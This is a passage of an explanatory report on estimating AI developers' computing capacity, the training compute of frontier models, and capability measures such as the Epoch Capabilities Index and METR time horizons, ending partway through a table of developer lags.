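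Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910B chips. That totals 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper end is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Colossus 2 has five to six times the operating power of Horinger, the Chinese site, but 14 times its computing capacity, so a comparison in megawatts would have greatly understated the gap. Nobody outside has checked the estimate of Horinger's capacity against the real number of chips. Cottier and Bye could show only that it was plausible, because it would require about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. The campus also probably serves many customers, so its capacity does not belong to any one developer.

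### From a site to a developer

Colossus 2 has the same difficulty. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Epoch AI lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX bought in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of the older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October, and Reflection AI signed a smaller deal. Anyone who credited both sites to SpaceXAI would overestimate its computing capacity and underestimate its competitors', and satellite images would not reveal the error.

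When a developer is part of a large company, the company's total computing capacity doesn't show how much the developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. But Google rents some of it to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses some for search, advertising and maps. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

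For these reasons, Epoch AI starts its estimate of each developer's capacity from the best evidence for that company, rather than simply adding up sites. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, multiplied by a rough share |
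| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, multiplied by a rough share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's statements about Colossus, and satellite images |

The estimate for Google DeepMind relies heavily on judgement. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equal to 5.0 million H100s and that about 69% were running. Google has said that roughly half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, an average of 46%, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had little evidence for the 35% and 57%, and its range for DeepMind's overall share is about a third to two thirds, so OpenAI's apparent lead over DeepMind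 is not reliable.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity starts with a figure from a competitor, which might have wanted to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about 52% of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide 977. Multiplying the weighted average of about 865 by 1,377 MW, the middle of the power range, gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

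Satellite evidence can partly check the estimate. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic probably used about 200,000 more in Mississippi. Together, the two sites account for a little over half of the estimated total. This is consistent with the total because Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere, but the satellite evidence alone would not have been enough to estimate it.

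### What spending adds

A company that rents its chips leaves a trail of bills wherever the chips are. Epoch AI converts spending into capacity as follows:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent for one hour × 8,760)

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing capacity at the start of 2025 from its spending, because it has no power figure for the company in 2024. The press reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending rose throughout that period, so Epoch AI puts the yearly rate at the start of 2025 at about $3.6 billion. At $1.95 an hour each, this would rent 209,000 H100-equivalents for all 8,760 hours of a year, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

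OpenAI's computing capacity can be estimated from its spending or from its electrical power. For the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents and the power method gives 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, they give 506,000 and 384,000, a gap of about 30%.

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public has since produced better figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's costs for the first half of the year close to the $9 billion that earlier press reports implied. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

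Rental prices have become much less stable. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for chips equal to roughly 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.34 for Meta's long contracts at the end of 2025. $40 billion a year would rent 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the lower price but only about a million at the higher one, which is fewer than Anthropic probably already had. The true number is presumably somewhere in between, but spending alone does not narrow the range much.

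Anthropic seems to have paid high prices for much of its computing capacity. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes the quarter's loss to capacity that Anthropic rented for short periods. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium for Colossus. If so, Anthropic's capacity has grown more slowly than its spending on it.

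The same filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing, or more than 22 years of spending at the third quarter's rate. Most of that must be for capacity that Anthropic does not yet have. Loan documents show more concretely what is coming, and they name the eventual user before there is a building to photograph. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that five data centre projects with 1.43 GW of IT power have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build capacity for Anthropic. Investors have separately committed $34.5 billion to provide the company with more than 1 GW of Google's chips. Adding the two capacities together would be a mistake, because the chips have to be housed somewhere, quite possibly in one of those five projects.

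### Why capacity is only a ceiling

Capacity limits how much computing a developer can do in a given time. Grok 4's training run would have taken one H100 about 40,000 years. OpenAI's capacity, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, could have done it in a little over eight days. In three months, OpenAI could therefore have done roughly ten times that much computing, or perhaps twenty times with faster 8-bit arithmetic. It could not have done a hundred times as much, so an outsider can reject a rumour that it trained a model with that much computing in three months.

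A developer with money can rent more computing capacity, so an estimate that is a few months old may already be too low. Anthropic, for example, added the whole of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, in a single deal.

How much a developer can do within the limit depends a good deal on how well it uses its computing capacity. Epoch AI notes that data centres draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Better software and hardware design also allow more work to be done at the same nominal speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

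More computing capacity doesn't reliably produce better models. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, Google DeepMind had about a third more capacity than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Yet in May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at programming with agents. Meta's largest disclosed training run of 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

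Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The half left for research and development is not all available for one large model. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released.

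## Estimating the compute used to train a particular model

Developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute they used for training, so outsiders estimate it from other details. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. An analyst can calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, or multiply the number of chips by the time they ran. If those figures aren't available, the analyst can estimate compute from the model's test scores.

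### Parameters times training data

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × number of passes through the data

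The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and processed 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens including repeats. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's more careful layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that form a lookup table for words and need almost no arithmetic. Such tables make up a much smaller part of today's large models, so the formula is more accurate for them.

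Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so an analyst who used the total would overestimate its training compute 23-fold.

Epoch AI prefers this method when it has both inputs, because the method doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran. Epoch usually has neither input for closed frontier models.

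### Chips times time

Training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, which a V100 can do at a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day, this gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

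OpenAI disclosed no such figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that the company used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 95 days and 33% utilisation, the formula gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The full ranges for time and utilisation give 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That spread is less than a factor of two, and an error in the leaked data is a bigger risk to the estimate.

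The number format can matter as much as utilisation. OpenAI said that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the company used 8-bit arithmetic, or 3 × 10²⁴ if it used 16-bit. An analyst can then put either result into the parameters formula to estimate the amount of training data, which OpenAI did not publish. This gives nearly 200 trillion tokens for 8-bit, or 100 trillion for 16-bit.

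### Working backwards from test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses a model's scores to estimate its training compute. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then reads a compute estimate for the new model off each curve and takes the median across all the benchmarks.

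For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this gave 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dario Amodei's remark that the model cost "a few $10M's to train" provides a rough check. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, that much compute would take about 25 million H100-hours and cost about $50 million, which is consistent with his remark.

Epoch AI also tested the method on models of known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. It overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6.

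The curves go out of date quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, curves fitted to two-year-old models would overestimate a new model's compute about ninefold. Epoch AI therefore uses only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. It also excludes *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because their scores depend partly on the compute they use for that working.

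### Precision labels

Epoch AI's documentation has three labels for how far a recorded value might be from the truth, each with a 90% range:

- *Confident* means within a factor of 3 either way. It applies when the developer reported the figure, or when the only assumption is an ordinary one such as utilisation.
- *Likely* means within a factor of 10. The developers of MedBERT, for example, reported a week on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the answer fourfold.
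- *Speculative* means within a factor of 31. It usually applies when Epoch AI has only plausible ranges for the main inputs.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative" instead. These look like the same scale, but Epoch AI has not applied it consistently. The list classes GPT-4 as low-precision, while the documentation gives it as an example of a speculative estimate. The table shows some entries from the list.

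| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Parameter count and amount of training data |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Training time, available chips, and statements from xAI and Elon Musk |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Second-hand reports of chips and training time |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and Amodei's remark about cost |
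| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Apparently benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with smaller Claude models and with rivals |
| o3 | No figure, but probably above 10²⁵ | Speculative | OpenAI's resources and the model o3 was probably built on |

An estimate can be labelled high-precision even if nobody outside the developer has checked its inputs. The Grok 3 estimate is only as reliable as what xAI and its owner chose to say. The Claude Opus 4 estimate has an even weaker basis. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it had estimated from test scores, and might be comparable with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

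### GPT-5 and the larger GPT-4.5

The figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is probably too low. Epoch AI separately estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic, the low ends of those ranges give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation, and the high ends give 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 50% utilisation. If the table's figure does come from test scores, it is low because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for a model trained with so much compute.

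GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was a better model, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less compute. The reason is how developers split training between two stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. *Post-training* then improves its behaviour and skills. Much of the post-training in recent models is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

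Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It combines an estimate for pre-training with an assumption that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 200%:

Total = pre-training compute × (1 + reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training)

A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train on 55 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning would bring the total to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it added 10%, 5 × 10²⁵ if it added 50%, and 10²⁶ if it added 200%, so this one assumption changes the answer nearly threefold. The pre-training figure is uncertain too. Online commentators have suggested anything from 4 billion to 250 billion active parameters for GPT-5.

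The range for reinforcement learning compute has to be wide because developers were increasing this compute so fast. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until recently most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new reinforcement learning techniques, and one estimate is that developers could increase the compute for these tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer's reinforcement learning compute would grow from 10% to 200% of its pre-training compute in a little over five months.

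The new techniques also explain why the larger model was weaker. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training as before. OpenAI could then train a smaller model with more reinforcement learning and overtake GPT-4.5 at useful tasks such as coding.

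In principle, OpenAI could have done the same with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, which are slower on a large model, and did not have enough suitable training tasks. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding, so a delay would have hurt OpenAI competitively. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

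Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and capability in another way. OpenAI built o1 and o3 by training existing models further, and Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took only 1% to 30% as much compute as the original training. o1 and o3 do much better than the original models on hard problems, partly because they use far more compute on each answer. The same trained model can therefore get quite different scores depending on how much compute it uses per answer.

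It is unclear what should count as training compute. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a small one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the large model's training compute should count towards the small one's total.

### Research runs that never become products

The final training run of a released model accounts for only a small part of a developer's computing. According to press reports based on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on computing for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, and the $1 billion was one year's share. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, for a total of just under $7 billion.

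Of this, $5 billion was for research and development. Epoch AI estimated that training the models OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

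These figures are rough, partly because the documents dated from September 2024 and included a forecast for the last three months of the year. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over four years, it spent $7 billion on research and development, and the final runs' share falls to about 7%. Either way, most of the money went on research that outsiders cannot trace to a product.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs took 12.3% of the research and development computing budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies catching up might spend proportionally more on final runs, since they can copy what already works instead of experimenting, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one family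 of video models, and drops to 12.2% without it.

These figures are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Reinforcement learning also has low utilisation, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about the actual rate.

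Published research does not fill the gap. Barnett, of MIRI, added up the compute used to develop each of 36 techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the papers that introduced them. The totals are lower bounds because papers tend to leave out failed experiments. About half of the techniques needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, so a developer can make useful discoveries with experiments far too small for outsiders to notice.

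A smaller final training run therefore doesn't mean that a developer is slowing down. In the year OpenAI released GPT-5, its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

### Inferring a closed model's size

Without a parameter count, an analyst cannot use the parameters formula, so analysts have tried several times to infer the sizes of closed models. One approach uses price and speed. Chips process all of a model's active parameters to produce each token, so on the same hardware a larger model is slower and costs more to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Both are far below the 1.8 trillion that GPT-4 reportedly had, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts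 estimate*.

The price includes an unknown profit margin. If half the price is profit, an analyst who assumed the developer sold at cost should roughly halve the estimate of the model's size. Speed depends on the type of chip, the number format and how many users' requests the developer processes together. An analyst usually has to guess all of these.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated models' parameter counts from how many questions about obscure facts they answer correctly. Unlike the answer to a maths problem, the opening date of a minor museum can't be derived by reasoning, so a model has to store it, which takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, with the help of AI and public databases, and tested 201 models. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in total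 parameters. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, or 3.5 trillion. A difference of two percentage points changes the estimate by about a third. When Li left open-weight models out of the fit one at a time, the median error was a factor of 1.48, but the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 either way, or 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The method also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer when unsure. Without extended reasoning, the estimate for Claude Opus falls from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

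Li's first version had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative score for a grade of questions to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturgeon and Chan did not trust either. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The later figures come from a revised version with no deductions and fewer faulty questions.

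xAI's models allow one check against a disclosed value. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports Musk telling investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That makes 3 trillion each for the older models, and Li's revised estimates are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, about a third too low. For Grok 4, this is still closer than the 1.7 trillion in a newsletter article from the model's launch, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. But it is a weak test, because Li's margins are so wide that any estimate from about 0.9 to 9.6 trillion would have been consistent with Musk's figure.

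Li's questions may be more useful for identifying which models share a pre-training run. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both got wrong, whereas models from different companies typically had no wrong answers in common. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 matched their predecessors less than 10% of the time, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the underlying model or changed it substantially. An analyst who assumed that these were minor updates to GPT-5 could miss several large training runs. Each comparison uses only 11 to 48 questions, so the results are suggestive at best.

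### Estimates for 2026 models

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that once reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training, developers would have to start increasing their total compute again to expand it further. Testing such predictions requires compute estimates for the newest models, and those estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

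Estimating a model's training compute takes more than a good estimate of its size. Li's method estimates total parameters, but the compute formula uses active parameters. In OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, 4% and 17% of the parameters are active. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 100 trillion tokens, which is purely a guess, training would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the lower share and 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the higher. The error in the size estimate could change either figure by a factor of three, and neither figure includes reinforcement learning.

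The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that training Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, took around 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times the estimate for GPT-4. Greenblatt called this speculation and based it on Anthropic's overall supply of computing, without any details of the training run. That supply was large enough for this. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take about 14 weeks on 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the capacity that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

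The same reasoning would allow half as much compute, or twice as much if Anthropic had committed half its chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that committing about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", which makes a figure well above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP unlikely. Josh You also expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If Greenblatt is right, that forecast was probably too cautious, unless reinforcement learning made up a good part of the total. Mythos's high test scores cannot establish how much compute it used, because better training methods could have produced them with less.

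## Testing released models and turning the differences into months

Test scores are the most direct evidence of what a released model can do, though they are a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, and METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. An analyst can convert a difference on either measure into a *lag*, the number of months by which one developer's capability trails another's.

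### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. At first it may be so hard that every model scores near zero, and a year or two later every new model scores near 100%. Often nobody has run the two models an analyst wants to compare on the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by giving every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind it:

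score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)])

- *score(m, b)* is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, from 0 to 1.
- *C(m)* is the model's capability.
- *D(b)* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- *α(b)* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. It is low if the questions vary a lot in difficulty.
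- *σ* is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts scores of 23%, 57% and 88%. For an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 0.5 and the same slope, it predicts 96%, 99.2% and 99.8%, so that test would barely distinguish GPT-4.5 from GPT-5.

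The equation also works in reverse, giving a model's capability from its score. A new model that scores 70% on the first benchmark must have a capability of about 2.28. It should then score about 29% on a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, even if nobody has tested it there. Evaluators can therefore compare models that have never taken the same test, provided that enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

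A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume the steady rise in capability over time that its estimates show. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit of the original scale about 24 points.

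Google DeepMind paid for this research, and two of its five authors work there, although the index ranks DeepMind's models against its competitors'. The code is public, so others can check the calculation. (Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the index.)

In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The faster trend is a straight line through 13 record-setting models. Extending that line to early December 2026 gives a score of 168.8 for the next model to set a record, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0.

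The rate depends somewhat on where the analyst starts the trend line. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the growth rate rose by 90%. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may not be general. It appeared mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers.

The bigger simplification is describing a model with one number. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did the opposite. A year later, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index restricted to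 software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. An analyst interested in which company will automate its own programming first should probably give more weight to the software engineering comparison.

### Measuring capability in human working time

Unlike ECI points, which have no everyday meaning, METR's *time horizon* is measured in minutes and hours of human work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR arrived at the figures it published until May 2026. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program to score the result. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a small model.

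Software engineers then made timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. METR took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. It had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the results of fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

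ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − k × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the model's ability, and k is how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which p is 0.5 and 0.8.

*tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum post, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve through those two points has an a of about 4.0 and a k of about 0.56. It gives GPT-5 a 97% chance of completing a two-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. A two-hour time horizon at 50% means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, so it can't reliably do two hours of someone's work. The model itself usually takes much less time than the person.

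METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of frontier models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

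These long horizons are much less certain than the short ones were. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so few were left to show where its limit lay. Human times for the longest tasks were also mostly guesses, since METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

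The new tasks should help, but they also make the 27 hours hard to compare with the earlier 12, because linking the two sets of tasks statistically introduces further error.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with the human task times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one engineer typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon would become 12 or 62 hours. Counting the attempts on which people failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its best engineers. If it had, those tasks would look too short, which could distort the doubling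 time as well.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length above that range. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed this range some time ago, so the irregularity affects comparisons with older or weaker models more than comparisons between today's leading models.

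METR's measure and the ECI agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, using this formula:

Time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about 180 minutes, compared with METR's 137 minutes. An ECI trend of 14 points a year is about 0.59 units on the original scale, which would multiply the time horizon nearly ninefold each year, doubling it every 3.8 months. That is close to METR's 3.6 months, but both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which makes the agreement less impressive.

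### Two ways to turn a gap into months

The simpler method divides the gap by the trend:

Lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

If scores rise by 14 points a year, a model 7 points behind the leader lags by 6 months. For time horizons, the analyst counts doublings, so a model with half the leader's horizon is one doubling behind, or about 3.6 months. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the lags, so they are more reliable than the horizons themselves.

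The other method is to look up when any model first reached the trailing model's score, then count the months from that date to the trailing model's release.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how the results can differ. It scored 152.0 on the ECI when the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. Dividing the 10.5-point gap by the trend's slope gives a lag of 9.0 months. But the first model to reach 152.0 was Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, only 6.9 months before GLM-5.2. Most of the difference arises because the leading models were below the trend line in autumn 2025. The line reached 152 in late September, almost two months before any model did.

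The table applies both methods to six developers, using the best model that each had in Epoch AI's data on 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model and release date | ECI (90% interval) | Lag from trend, months | Lag from dates, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
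| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.2 | 4.9 |
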